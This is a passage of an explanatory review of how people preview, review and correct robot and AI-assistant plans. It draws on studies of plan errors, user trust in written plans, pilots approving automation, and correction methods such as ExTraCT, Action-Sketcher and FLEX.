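The burger plan had the robot place a sausage before picking it up. The robot did not carry out the first step because its gripper was empty, then picked up the sausage and never put it down. In the second task, the cook in the video had dropped potatoes into an open pot. The robot's pot had a lid on, so the arm released a toy eggplant, the stand-in for a potato, onto the lid. In the third task, the cook had stacked slices of tomato in a sandwich, but the robot had a whole tomato. It put the tomato on the bacon, and the top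 slice of bread fell off.

Lu and colleagues then asked an AI model, GPT-6 Sol, to correct the plans, and varied the information they gave it. The model could fix the burger plan with just a record of whether the gripper was holding anything after each step. To fix the pot plan, it also needed the robot's camera image, which showed the lid. For the sandwich plan, it needed a frame from the cooking video as well. With that frame, 15 of its 30 corrections added the cutting steps, compared with none of 30 without it.

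The reviewer in this experiment was software, and it worked from a failed attempt rather than a preview. A person might do better with the sandwich, since most people know a whole tomato won't sit flat between slices of bread. But nobody could learn about the lid from the words "place the potato in the pot". For both tasks, another AI model that judged only the text of the plans gave the faulty and corrected versions the same score.

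A reviewer can see the scene and still misunderstand it. Lu and colleagues had to give GPT-6 Sol a list of the objects on the table because, without one, the model mistook the toy pot with its lid for an open bowl.

The project also had online workers review plans for a larger set of simulated kitchen tasks, after the software had already corrected them. The workers left only 28% of the plans unchanged, so people can evidently find plenty to change in a written plan. However, Lu and colleagues treated the workers' versions as the right answers, so the figure doesn't show how many real faults the workers missed or how many good steps they changed.

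### Counting missing and misplaced steps

In *VerifyLLM*, Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025) counted the errors in plans that five small language models wrote for 71 household instructions. The models were Llama 3.2 (1 billion and 3 billion parameters), Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion), Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) and Kanana Nano (2.1 billion). Depending on the model, the average plan had 10.2 to 10.3 missing actions, 7.5 to 10.5 unnecessary actions and 13.9 to 17.6 ordering errors.

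These numbers look disastrous, but the method of counting inflates them. The researchers compared each plan with a single reference plan, position by position. If the reference has n actions r₁, …, rₙ and the model's plan has m actions g₁, …, gₘ, then

order errors = (number of positions i, up to the shorter plan's length, where gᵢ ≠ rᵢ) + max(0, m − n).

Suppose the reference plan is "find the mug, pick it up, carry it to the coaster, put it down", and the model leaves out "find the mug". The plan has one missing action, but the formula also counts three order errors, because the other three actions have each moved up one place, though they are still in the right order. A plan that does the job in a different but equally good way also scores badly. The models differed sixfold in size but had almost the same number of missing actions, which suggests that this count depends more on the reference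 plans than on the models.

The models are also tiny by current standards, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a robot's plan would be wrong today. The more useful result concerns the automated check that Grigorev and colleagues built, which goes through the plan one action at a time and shows an AI model each action with its neighbours. The AI model can keep, move or delete the action, or insert something that has to happen first. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea has two steps for pouring the tea but none for putting tea in the cup. The check should delete the second pouring step and insert one for adding a tea bag.

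With Claude as the checker, order errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, while missing actions barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.2. With the smallest Llama model as the checker, missing actions rose to 11.2. The flaws in the counting affect these comparisons too, but the comparisons fit the burger result, where a simple record of the gripper's state was enough to reveal the wrong order. Software can already catch many of the errors that a careful reader would find most easily, so a human reviewer would add more by noticing missing steps and problems in the scene.

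### Six plans and 248 readers

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people review written plans, using a software assistant rather than a robot. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. For each of six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking flights, it wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation.

The researchers divided the 248 online participants into four groups of 60 to 64. Two groups could edit the plan before the assistant started, and two could not. Within each pair, one group could check and correct each action during execution, while the other had to accept whatever the assistant did. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. The researchers rated the quality of each plan from 1 to 5, both as the assistant wrote it and after any edits.

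Three of the original plans were faulty and three were perfect. The table shows the share of people who trusted each plan, counting only the 127 who couldn't edit it, so all of them judged the same text.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Share who trusted it | Original quality | Quality in the two editing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions under one main step | 84% | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
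| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 84% | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | A final step that the assistant has no means of doing | 94% | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Set alarms | None | 96% | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | None | 85% | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

On average, these readers trusted 87% of the faulty plans and 87% of the perfect ones. If distrusting a plan counts as flagging it, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate were both 13%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of zero, no better than chance. In the experiment by Rosen and colleagues, people who used a headset to look for collisions had an average d′ of 1.79.

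The comparison is unfair to the readers in one respect, because the faults were specific to this assistant. The currency plan said to buy euros and then sell dollars, which is what the user wanted. But both transactions came under step 2, and the assistant performs only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but anyone who forgot it would see nothing wrong with the plan.

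This error doesn't fit any of the three kinds described so far, because the words are right but the software interprets them unexpectedly. Robots can have the same problem. One kitchen plan in Lu and colleagues' study included the step "add bottled water on grill". A person would take this to mean pouring some water, but the software translates "add" as "place", so the robot would stand the bottle on the grill.

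Trusting a faulty plan was not always a mistake. The plan for paying a credit card bill lacked a step, but the assistant still paid the bill correctly for 78% of the people who had no say in the plan or its execution. The perfect plan for the Japan trip led to a correct result for only 6% of the same group because the assistant usually chose an unsuitable itinerary. Some people may have judged the assistant's general competence rather than the plan itself.

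### When editing makes a plan worse

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing helped a little with the currency plan, where 10% to 13% got both transactions with editing and nobody did without it. The credit card plan didn't improve, and the TV repair plan got slightly worse.

Editing made all the perfect plans worse. In the alarm task, it also made the final result worse, which was correct for 89% to 95% of the people who couldn't edit the plan and 75% to 82% of those who could. In the terms used for previews, these edits were false alarms that people acted on. The formula for the expected gain includes the loss from rejecting sound plans, but it leaves out the chance that a reviewer who can edit will make a sound plan faulty.

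Participants used the delete button 394 times, the add-step button 183 times and the split-step button 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have removed details that seemed obvious to them but that the assistant needed, though He and colleagues don't report which deletions made the plans worse. A reader who wants a shorter plan is unlikely to think much about what is missing from it.

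Checking each action during execution clearly improved the result for only one task, the trip to Japan, where it raised the share of correct outcomes from about 5% to 23%. The error was easier to see then because the assistant had named a particular itinerary, which people could compare with the request. The simulation also let people repeat a step if they disliked its result, but this helps less when a robot's action has already caused damage.

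He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty plans because they were plausible. The plans were tidy and logically numbered, and they covered most of each request. One participant left most of them unchanged because "they looked fine". Across all the groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

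These numbers may not apply directly to robots. The tasks were simulated office errands, so participants had no real desk to look at and couldn't break anything. They earned only an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result, which gave them little reason to study the text. There were only six plans, and the three faulty ones were all for the tasks that people considered riskier, so the effects of faults and of risk can't be separated. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but its plans would be at least as well written, and good writing seems to be part of what misled people. The study is good evidence that people don't review a plan carefully just because they can read and edit it, but it doesn't measure what share of a modern robot's errors they would miss.

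### Pilots who approve what they did not expect

Airline pilots are trained to check instructions, and they have more at stake than online participants. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. In each descent, air traffic control sent a series of clearances (instructions about route, altitude or speed). The aircraft's automated systems proposed to carry them out, and the pilots could approve or refuse. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilots refuse or step in.

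Earlier, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divided such conflicts into two types. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as when it tells the pilots to descend to an altitude above their current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want. They also made the display, as either text or graphics, one of the factors to study.

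The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting what it would do.

Olson gives an example of automation doing too much. On some aircraft, when a pilot selects a different runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits that the crew entered earlier. The deletion makes sense if the new runway requires an approach from the opposite direction, but not if it is parallel to the old one. Pilots tend to check that the automation has done what they asked, so they often miss a deletion they didn't ask for.

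The same thing could easily happen when a language model rewrites a robot's plan. Suppose the approved plan says "carry the mug behind the screen and put it on the blue coaster", and the person asks for the red coaster instead. The model changes the coaster but also drops the words "behind the screen", so the plan no longer keeps the coffee away from the laptop. The person checks only the colour and approves the plan.

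An impossible clearance, like the closed pot example, is wrong only in the present situation. "Descend to 12,000 feet" is a normal instruction unless the aircraft is at 10,000 feet. Olson reports that pilots were less likely to notice such a clearance when the system loaded it into the flight computer automatically. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them started looking for a fault in the autopilot.

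Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots who had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation detected fewer conflicts. The first result makes sense because people check less when they trust the source of an instruction. The second is surprising because we might expect a distrustful pilot to look harder. It suggests that telling people to be suspicious of a robot won't necessarily make them better at finding its mistakes.

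### Whether better displays would solve the problem

Defenders of plan review can reply that these experiments tested bad displays and unprepared readers. The best support for this reply comes from *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992). The study compared clearances delivered to the cockpit by voice, as text on a separate screen, and as graphics on the flight displays, with the new route drawn on the map. Nine airline pilots flew simulated descents in which two of every five clearances were unacceptable. Some led into a thunderstorm, and others had faulty routes, such as one that ended at the wrong airport.

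| Result | Voice | Text | Graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty clearances noticed at some point | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| Storm clearances rejected immediately | 56% | 52% | 100% |

With so few pilots, the difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the difference in the second row is too large to explain that way. The map already showed the weather, so a pilot could see the proposed route run into a storm. With text, the pilot had to know where the named points were and imagine the line between them. Written plans for robots have the same weakness. "Carry the mug to the coaster" doesn't mention the laptop, but a line drawn across a camera image shows that the laptop is in the way.

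Graphics helped less with faults that had no visible obstacle. Pilots eventually noticed 96% of the storm clearances but only 55% of the faulty routes. They also had more trouble picking out some details, such as altitude limits and runway changes, in the graphics than in the text. Hahn and Hansman therefore recommend showing both. Gad's small study of cube stacking also suggests that showing both is useful, since people found the hardest fault by comparing the text with the animation.

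Another proposed remedy is to highlight whatever has changed. Olson recommends using colour, brightness or sound to draw attention to important information. In a simulator study Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight computer still missed an error on it because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. For the mug, a display could show the deleted words "behind the screen" crossed out in red. This should help people notice unexpected changes, but there is little direct evidence. Hahn and Hansman's graphics flashed new information in green and orange, but they also showed the route on a map, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Highlighting changes also can't reveal a step that was missing from the first version.

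Training and experience don't reliably help people notice errors. The pilots who missed so many conflicts were professionals. According to Olson, those with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten some of their initial training and didn't yet have enough experience to replace it. In He and colleagues' study, people who knew more about language models were no better at telling which plans to trust. Olson suggests letting pilots practise on a desktop simulator with scenarios that expose the automation's limits. That seems more promising than general familiarity, but it is an untested proposal. A second reviewer may not help much either. Olson notes that a second pilot catches relatively few errors because both pilots see the situation similarly.

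It might also help to make approval take more effort. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended that when a computer suggests a single course of action, the operator should have to carry it out by hand or by voice, which would encourage them to review it. Olson's finding about automatically loaded clearances supports this idea. Hahn and Hansman's results are some evidence against it, because pilots noticed 64% of the faulty routes when the computer loaded them and 42% when they had to type them in. The samples were small and the simulator's keyboard was unfamiliar, but the likely explanation is that typing leaves people less attention for judging whether the route is a good one. Making a person retype "put the mug on the coaster" would probably focus them more on spelling than on whether the plan is right.

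He and colleagues propose showing the action that the software intends to perform beside each step of the plan. In the currency task, step 2 would have had "buy euros" beside it and nothing about selling dollars, so people could have seen the missing transaction before the assistant started. On a robot, "add bottled water on grill" would have "place bottle on grill" beside it. He and colleagues haven't tested this display. It would let people see some misinterpretations in the text, but they would still need to look at the stove to know that the pot has a lid on.

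## How people correct a plan and what the robot learns from it

A person who sees the virtual mug pass over the keyboard still has to get the robot to change its plan. In the formula for the expected gain from a preview, c is the share of flagged faults that people correct before the robot moves. This share depends heavily on which corrections the robot accepts, since someone who can only press "reject" has to hope that the next plan is better.

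In most studies of correction, researchers tell people what is wrong or what the robot should achieve. These studies are a reasonable guide to c, but they can't show how many of the faults people would have noticed by themselves.

### Five kinds of correction

| Correction | With the mug | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reject and replan | The person turns down the route over the keyboard | What was wrong with the route |
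| Move a waypoint or goal | They drag one point of the route behind the screen | Why the point moved |
| Add a forbidden region | They put a virtual block over the laptop | Why that space is off limits |
| Redraw a sketch | They mark the right mug on the camera image and draw a new route | Distance from the camera, and the reason |
| Say what is wrong | They say "keep the coffee away from my laptop" | How far away is far enough |

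The table lists corrections roughly in order of how much the robot can learn from them, starting with the least. A rejection rules out a single route. If the planner picks routes at random and one in five avoids the laptop, the person will need to view five routes on average to find a good one. A planner that always returns the shortest route will keep proposing the same one.

Moving a waypoint sets one position, and the planner works out the rest of the route. A forbidden region rules out every route through a space, including routes the planner hasn't proposed yet, and it can stay in place for later plans. But a region drawn over a laptop doesn't move when someone moves the laptop. A new sketch can change at once which object the robot grasps, where it grasps it and what route it takes.

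A correction in words can do any of these things and also give a reason, which the robot needs when the desk looks different. It is also the least exact kind of correction, because "away from my laptop" fits thousands of routes and the software has to choose one.

### Talking, drawing and guiding by hand

*Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands* (Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of correcting the same plan. A robot arm had to carry a bottle of wine to a cocktail shaker and pour, but its planned route passed dangerously close to a tower of crystal glasses. People made the route safer by giving an instruction in words, moving the real arm by hand, drawing a new route, or setting the planner's obstacle-avoidance weights with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers conducted ten interviews.

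| Method | Average rounds | Success rate | Average time | Predictability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1.33 | 100% | 81 s | 72 |
| Guiding by hand | 1.78 | 56% | 139 s | 96 |
| Drawing | 1.89 | 65% | 120 s | 88 |
| Setting weights | 4.00 | 92% | 284 s | 48 |

The success rates seem to be per attempt rather than per person. For guiding by hand, 16 attempts by nine people would give the average of 1.78 rounds, and nine successes in those 16 attempts would give the 56% success rate. If so, people who failed often tried again rather than giving up.

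Hand-guided and drawn routes often failed because the arm's joints couldn't follow them. The language system starts from a route the arm can already follow and bends it, which probably explains why it had no such failures. Its input is the original route as 100 points, the names and positions of the objects on the table, and the person's sentence. One pretrained language model encodes the sentence, and another compares it with the object names to identify the object the person means. A neural network then predicts the new route point by point. It learned this from 10,000 artificial examples of routes before and after a correction.

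The system changes the route only as seen from above and keeps the original heights, so it could take the mug around the laptop but couldn't lift it higher. The comparison also favours language, because keeping away from an object is the kind of request in the training examples. Someone who wanted the bottle to stop four centimetres to the left might do better dragging a point.

People found the results of their spoken or written instructions less predictable than routes they had drawn or guided themselves. This is because the software chooses the details when it follows an instruction, so a second preview is more important after an instruction than after a person draws or guides the route.

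### Moving points on a phone

In *Online and Offline Robot Programming via Augmented Reality Workspaces* (Thoo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021), 18 people used an Android phone to program a robot arm to pull a peg out of a board and drop it into a box. All 18 succeeded when they controlled the real arm live through the phone.

Participants also tried the task in a virtual copy of the workspace, which is closer to editing a preview. They had five minutes to place points. The app showed the points as transparent grippers and joined them with a yellow curve. The real arm then ran the plan. Anyone whose plan failed could see what had gone wrong and got one more minute to adjust the points. In this condition, 13 of the 18 participants (72%) succeeded.

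Participants had trouble seeing when the gripper lined up with the peg and when the peg was over the box. The handles for moving the gripper were also hard to control when the direction of movement pointed almost straight into the screen, because a tiny finger movement then sent the gripper a long way. People who walked around to look from other sides worked faster and more accurately. Only seven of the 18 participants said they would use the app to program industrial robots, and many of the others were worried about its precision.

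Lining up the virtual fingers with a peg takes more precision than the mug's route behind a laptop screen, so people would probably do better than 72% with the route. Moving the fingers onto the mug's handle would be about as hard as the peg task.

Thoo and colleagues also let people put red boxes around obstacles, but their planner doesn't avoid the boxes, so users have to move the points until the curve misses them. ERUPT's planner treats a virtual block as solid and finds a way around it. The two displays could look identical, and someone used to ERUPT might put a box over the laptop in the phone app and wrongly assume that the mug was now safe to move.

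### When "further" becomes "closer"

A robot can misinterpret a sentence and do the opposite of what the person asked. *ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) makes such errors easier to trace. Its software generates two changes for every object on the table, moving closer to it and moving further away, and adds six general ones: up, down, left, right, forwards and backwards. Each change comes with a few typical phrases, such as "keep a bigger distance from the bowl". A language model turns these phrases and the person's sentence into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the software picks the change whose phrase has the most similar embedding to that of the person's sentence. It then moves the points of the route in the corresponding direction and adjusts the route so that the arm can follow it.

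Fifteen people tested the system in simulation with 15 corrections each, some supplied by the researchers and some their own. The system changed the route correctly in 88% of cases, compared with 56% for LaTTe, a three-dimensional successor to the system of Bucker and colleagues. In a test with a real arm and five people, the rates were 98% for the system and 67% for LaTTe.

On more than 65,000 artificial examples, LaTTe was right 93% of the time about directions such as up or left, but only 53% of the time about moving closer to or further from an object, which is close to guessing. Yow and colleagues traced part of the problem to the embeddings, in which an instruction can be slightly more similar to its opposite than to a rewording. On a scale where 1 means identical, "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat" scored 0.91 for similarity with "Stay closer to the Egyptian cat", and 0.90 with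 "Walk a lot further away from the Egyptian cat".

ExTraCT uses embeddings too, and it makes the same kind of mistake less often. It failed on 27 of the 225 corrections in simulation:

- Twelve asked for something outside its list of changes, such as "Move below the fridge".
- Ten asked for two changes at once, such as moving away from a bottle and then closer to a cup.
- Five matched the wrong phrase. One of these moved the arm towards a pineapple when the person had said to stay further away from it.

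In the mug example, this last kind of error would move the coffee closer to the laptop when the person had asked the robot to keep it away. A second preview would show the new route, and ExTraCT could also display the phrase it had matched. Even someone who has trouble judging distances in the picture could easily recognise that "Decrease distance to laptop" is wrong. The system can also warn the user instead of guessing when its best match is weak.

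The accuracy figures use a lenient test for corrections about distance. A correction counts as right if the closest point of the route moves in the right direction at all, so moving one millimetre further from the laptop would pass. ExTraCT also does not account for how strongly people word a correction, so "a bit further" and "much further" have the same effect.

### Several rounds and an undo button

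If the robot waits to move, a correction rarely has to work the first time. Ten people used the behaviour-tree system of Merlo and colleagues to extend a tray-wiping plan, making 2.4 requests on average. Three gave a single precise command that named the points the sponge should touch and their order. Two added one point at a time. Others made broad requests such as "clean also the bottom part".

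Some of the partly satisfying results included only some of the requested changes, and others included extra ones. After the three unsatisfactory results, people restored the previous plan and tried again. Without an undo button, a person would have to fix the model's new mistake as well as the original one. One person was only partly satisfied even though the model had done what they asked, probably because they had left two points out of the request.

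In a separate trial, a researcher corrected a faulty wiping plan by telling the language model that the task was to clean a tray with a sponge. The plan had the sponge hovering above the tray at some points and pressing down into it at others. The model changed every wrong height to "touching" and made the arm less stiff, so that it pressed more gently. Someone dragging waypoints would have had to correct each height separately and couldn't have changed the stiffness.

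### Action-Sketcher's points, boxes and arrows

Sketches on a camera image are a compromise between dragging and talking. They can show which object a person means without requiring a full trajectory. Tan, Co and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sketcher*, trained a vision-language-action model to draw a sketch before each part of a task. Unlike MolmoAct's line, which covers the whole movement, each sketch covers only the next subtask. It can contain three kinds of mark:

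- A box (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) surrounds an object or region that the robot should work with.
- A point (x, y) marks a precise place, such as a handle to grasp or a position to pass through.
- An arrow shows movement. A straight arrow joins two points, and a rotation arrow gives a point, an axis (x, y or z) and a direction of turn.

For the mug, the sketch might have a box around the mug, a point on its handle and an arrow to the coaster. A person who wants a different route could add a point behind the screen, then draw one arrow to that point and another from it to the coaster. Like MolmoAct's line, the marks don't show distance from the camera. Rotation arrows show that an object will tilt, which a line for the gripper can't, but they don't give the angle.

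The model works in a loop. It takes the camera images, the instruction and a list of the subtasks already done, then outputs the next subtask and the coordinates of the marks. Software draws the marks on the image, and the part of the model that generates movements takes this image as input. The model returns to reasoning when it finishes a subtask, when something goes wrong or when a person intervenes. It doesn't produce the next sketch until then, so a person can't approve the whole job in advance and leave.

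The arm performed much worse without the sketch. Its success at stacking simulated blocks fell from 34.5% to 9.8%, and the share of subtasks it completed when tidying a real table fell from 52% to 15%. Removing only the points reduced performance more than removing only the boxes or only the arrows.

Tan and colleagues attributed 66% of failures to the reasoning stage, including 61% to inaccurate sketches. Another 19% came from generating the movements, and 12% from switching between reasoning and acting at the wrong time. This helps reviewers, because most of the errors appear in sketches, which they can see and change.

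The researchers then let a human supervisor pause the robot before it acted and make small edits to the sketch. The table shows the share of subtasks completed in three real-world tasks and the share of the original failures that the edits removed.

| Task | Without edits | With edits | Subtasks still failing | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a table | 52.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 48% |
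| Pour tea | 27.6% | 44.0% | 56.0% | 23% |
| Pick and place | 67.0% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 56% |

The gains are large, but Tan and colleagues are wrong to call the results near-perfect. More than half of the tea-pouring subtasks still failed. Most jobs also need several subtasks to go right. If a tidying job had four subtasks, each with an independent 75% chance of success, the robot would finish the job only 32% of the time.

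The failure breakdown suggests an upper limit on what editing could achieve. If the sketch causes 61% of failures in every task, a supervisor who corrected every bad sketch perfectly would prevent about that share. Pick and place came close to this limit, but pouring tea didn't, perhaps because the arm still has to pour well and a correct sketch doesn't specify how far or how quickly to tilt the pot.

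Very small edits may have no effect. During training, the researchers shifted the boxes and points a little so that the model could handle slightly inaccurate sketches. As a result, the model may also not respond when a person moves a point by a few pixels on purpose.

### One edit, several motives

Editing a sketch corrects one subtask on one occasion. Unless the robot learns from the edit, it can make the same mistake again, and the person will have to correct it again. To learn from the edit, the robot can treat it as evidence of what the person wants in general and change how it scores future plans.

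*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) sets out a standard model for this kind of learning. As in the mug example, a trip's score is R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) is now the sum of the features over the whole trip. People tend to produce trips that score well, but not perfectly, by their own weights, so the probability of a trip is proportional to e^R(ξ).

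A correction can be treated as a choice between two trips, the old one and the new one. The chance that a person with weights w prefers the new one is then

P(new over old | w) = e^R(new) / (e^R(new) + e^R(old)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · ΔΦ)),

where ΔΦ = Φ(new) − Φ(old) is the change in the features. This is the logistic function. If the edit makes no difference to anything the person cares about, w · ΔΦ is 0 and the chance is 50%. The better the new trip is by the person's own weights, the closer the chance gets to 100%.

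Suppose the person drags the mug's route from above the keyboard to behind the screen. The features are still the mug's distance from the laptop, its distance from the person, its height above the table and how upright it stays. In invented units, the edit adds 2 to the distance from the laptop and 2 to the distance from the person, who is sitting in front of it. It lowers the mug by 1, because the arm no longer has to clear the keyboard, and leaves the tilt unchanged, so ΔΦ = (2, 2, −1, 0).

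The robot starts by giving each of four motives a probability of 25%. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that motive would prefer the new route, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

| Motive | Weights w | w · ΔΦ | Chance of preferring the new route | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the laptop | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 88% | 29% |
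| Keep hot coffee away from me | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 88% | 29% |
| Keep the mug low | (0, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 73% | 24% |
| Keep the cup upright | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 50% | 17% |

The edit fully specifies the route, but the robot learns very little from it about the person's reason. Protecting the laptop and protecting the person are equally likely explanations. The difference matters only once someone moves the laptop to the far side of the desk. A robot that has concluded that it should keep coffee away from the person might then carry the mug straight over the laptop.

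Suppose the person makes a second correction in the new layout, dragging the route away from the laptop and towards themselves, so that ΔΦ = (2, −2, 0, 0). The probability that they are trying to protect the laptop rises to 52%, and the probability that they are trying to keep coffee away from themselves falls to 7%. The second correction helps because the laptop and the person are now on opposite sides of the route, whereas they were on the same side during the first.

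The 24% for keeping the mug low is also a problem, because the person may never have thought about height. They moved one point sideways, and the planner then lowered the mug by itself. The formula treats every difference between the two trips as something the person chose. A robot could reduce this error by counting only the features the person changed directly, but it would then miss any side effects the person noticed and liked.

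More edits won't help the robot learn why a person changed the plan if the true reason isn't among its features. For example, someone might move the route because the arm was blocking their webcam. The robot would still divide probability among the four reasons in its model, all of which would be wrong.

### FLEX and the reason behind a sentence

Language can supply both the reason and the missing feature. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses words to decide which features matter and demonstrations to decide how much. In its main example, a robot is carrying coffee past a laptop, a phone and a wooden bowl, and a person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

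A language model, GPT-4o, then edits the robot's list of features in three steps:

1. It checks whether the existing features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it adds one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. It infers the broader intention, which here is to protect electronics, and rewrites the feature to include the phone.
3. It goes through the list and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from the bowl.

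The researchers first tested FLEX on a 9 × 9 grid, where a simulated robot had to avoid things like a hot stove. They scored each route from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven scenarios that needed different combinations of the three steps. ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features, scored 1.00 when adding a feature was enough and 0.59 when the robot had to broaden a feature it already had.

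They then gave a simulated arm five corrections in a row, changing the objects on the table between corrections. FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they picked up features irrelevant to the task. A robot that only adds rules could keep avoiding a spot long after the object there is gone.

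Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, took part in the user study. Each used FLEX, ALGAE and a method that starts with a long list of features and only removes features from it. For each method, they saw the arm's current route in simulation beside the route it should take, and typed a correction. They did this five times, and the arm's behaviour changed after each correction.

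They rated FLEX higher than both alternatives for understanding what they meant, and higher than ALGAE for doing the task well and avoiding unintended effects. The differences in ease of use were small enough that they could be due to chance. WATTBA's *Robot leidt uit één correctie af wat je eigenlijk bedoelt* (2026), a Dutch news report on the work, gives MIT's figure of about five seconds for an update, so a person could wait for a new preview without much trouble.

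The study is good evidence that ordinary typed sentences contain enough information for this kind of learning, but weaker evidence about people correcting their own robots. The researchers chose the preference in advance and showed participants the right route, so participants didn't have to notice a problem or work out what they wanted. The arm was simulated because some of the other methods made it move erratically. The researchers later tested the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preference.

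FLEX ignores words about degree. "Stay even further away from the laptop" refers to a feature FLEX already has, so the word "further" changes nothing, and the robot has to learn the right distance from demonstrations. Dragging a waypoint gives the robot an exact position but no reason for it, so the two kinds of correction complement each other. For example, a person could drag the route behind the screen and say, "because of the laptop".

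Broadening a rule also means guessing what the person wants. Most people who want coffee kept away from a laptop would want it kept away from a phone too, but someone who wants the mug beside their phone would find the robot too cautious. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX handles widely shared preferences better than personal ones. Removing features is even riskier. If the model dropped the preference for keeping the mug upright because it seemed irrelevant to a complaint about the bowl, the robot could start tilting the mug, and the person would have no reason to check for it.

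### Showing what the robot has learned

A preview of one trip can't reveal most of these errors, because a robot that has learned the wrong rule may still plan a perfect route for the mug. To catch the error, a person needs to see the rule itself or what the robot would do on a different desk.

*Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching using Augmented Reality* (2018) describes a robot that had learned to open ordinary bottles and then had to open a medicine bottle with a safety lock. While the robot worked, a HoloLens headset showed the user its knowledge as a branching diagram. The user saw that the diagram had no step for pushing the cap down and added one. This changed the robot's knowledge of how to open bottles, whereas guiding its hand through one push might have opened only that bottle.

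Diehl and colleagues built a preview for checking tasks that a robot has been taught. It shows a wrong action but not the rule behind it.

*ARC-LfD* (Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) goes further by letting people edit the rules directly. The robot first learns a skill from several demonstrations in which a person moves its arm by hand. Software divides the skill into keyframes, each storing a range of acceptable positions. A headset displays one virtual gripper for each keyframe, coloured from green to grey to show the order. Any gripper that breaks a rule turns bright red.

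The user can add three types of rule and see each one in place on the table. A flat plane sets a height that the gripper must stay above or below. A cone shows how far the gripper may tilt. A cylinder keeps it over a particular spot, such as a container it has to drop something into. After the user assigns a rule to some of the keyframes, the software draws sample positions from each of those keyframes, discards any that break the rule, and relearns the keyframe from the rest. The user then looks at the new version and can edit it again, and nobody has to repeat the demonstrations.

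A tilt rule on every keyframe between the desk and the coaster would record that the mug should stay upright, and it would still apply if the coaster moved. None of the three rule types can express "keep away from the laptop", although the researchers present them as examples that developers could extend. The rules apply to the keyframes, and a motion planner fills in the path between them, so the mug could in principle tilt between two upright keyframes. Three case studies by Luebbers and colleagues show that such repairs are possible but don't measure how often ordinary users would get them right.

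Visible rules work well when the user knows which rule is missing. They help less when several explanations fit the user's edit, as with the edit to the mug's route. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) argues that a robot should also show the alternative goals it considers likely, and prompt the person when it needs more guidance. After the edit, the headset could draw a desk with the laptop on the far side and two routes across the desk, one that avoids the laptop and one that avoids the person. The person's choice would give the robot as much information as the second correction did, and the person could make it before the robot risked spilling any coffee.

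## What review costs and when it is worth asking for

Reviewing a plan takes time whether or not the plan has a fault. If a robot rarely makes mistakes and they are easy to clean up, a person may spend more time checking its plans than they would have spent cleaning up its mistakes.

### Where the time goes

The most obvious drawback of review is the time spent looking, which was about 12 seconds per motion when Rosen and colleagues' participants used a headset. The person also has to wait for the planner to finish before they can look, and the arm stands idle while they decide.

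A person sets up the display once per session, so the setup time per plan falls as they review more plans. If putting on a headset and aligning it with the robot takes two minutes, setup adds two minutes to the review of a single plan, but only three seconds per plan if the person reviews 40.

False alarms lead to needless changes. A person who drags an already good route further from the laptop has to wait for a new plan and then check that one too. The edit can also introduce a fault, as happened when people edited the perfect plans in He and colleagues' study.

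Finally, repeated requests wear down attention. A stopwatch won't reveal this cost, since a tired reviewer may answer faster while catching fewer faults.

### When a review pays for itself

If we measure everything in seconds, a review is worthwhile when

p · d · r · L > c + (1 − p) · a · w.

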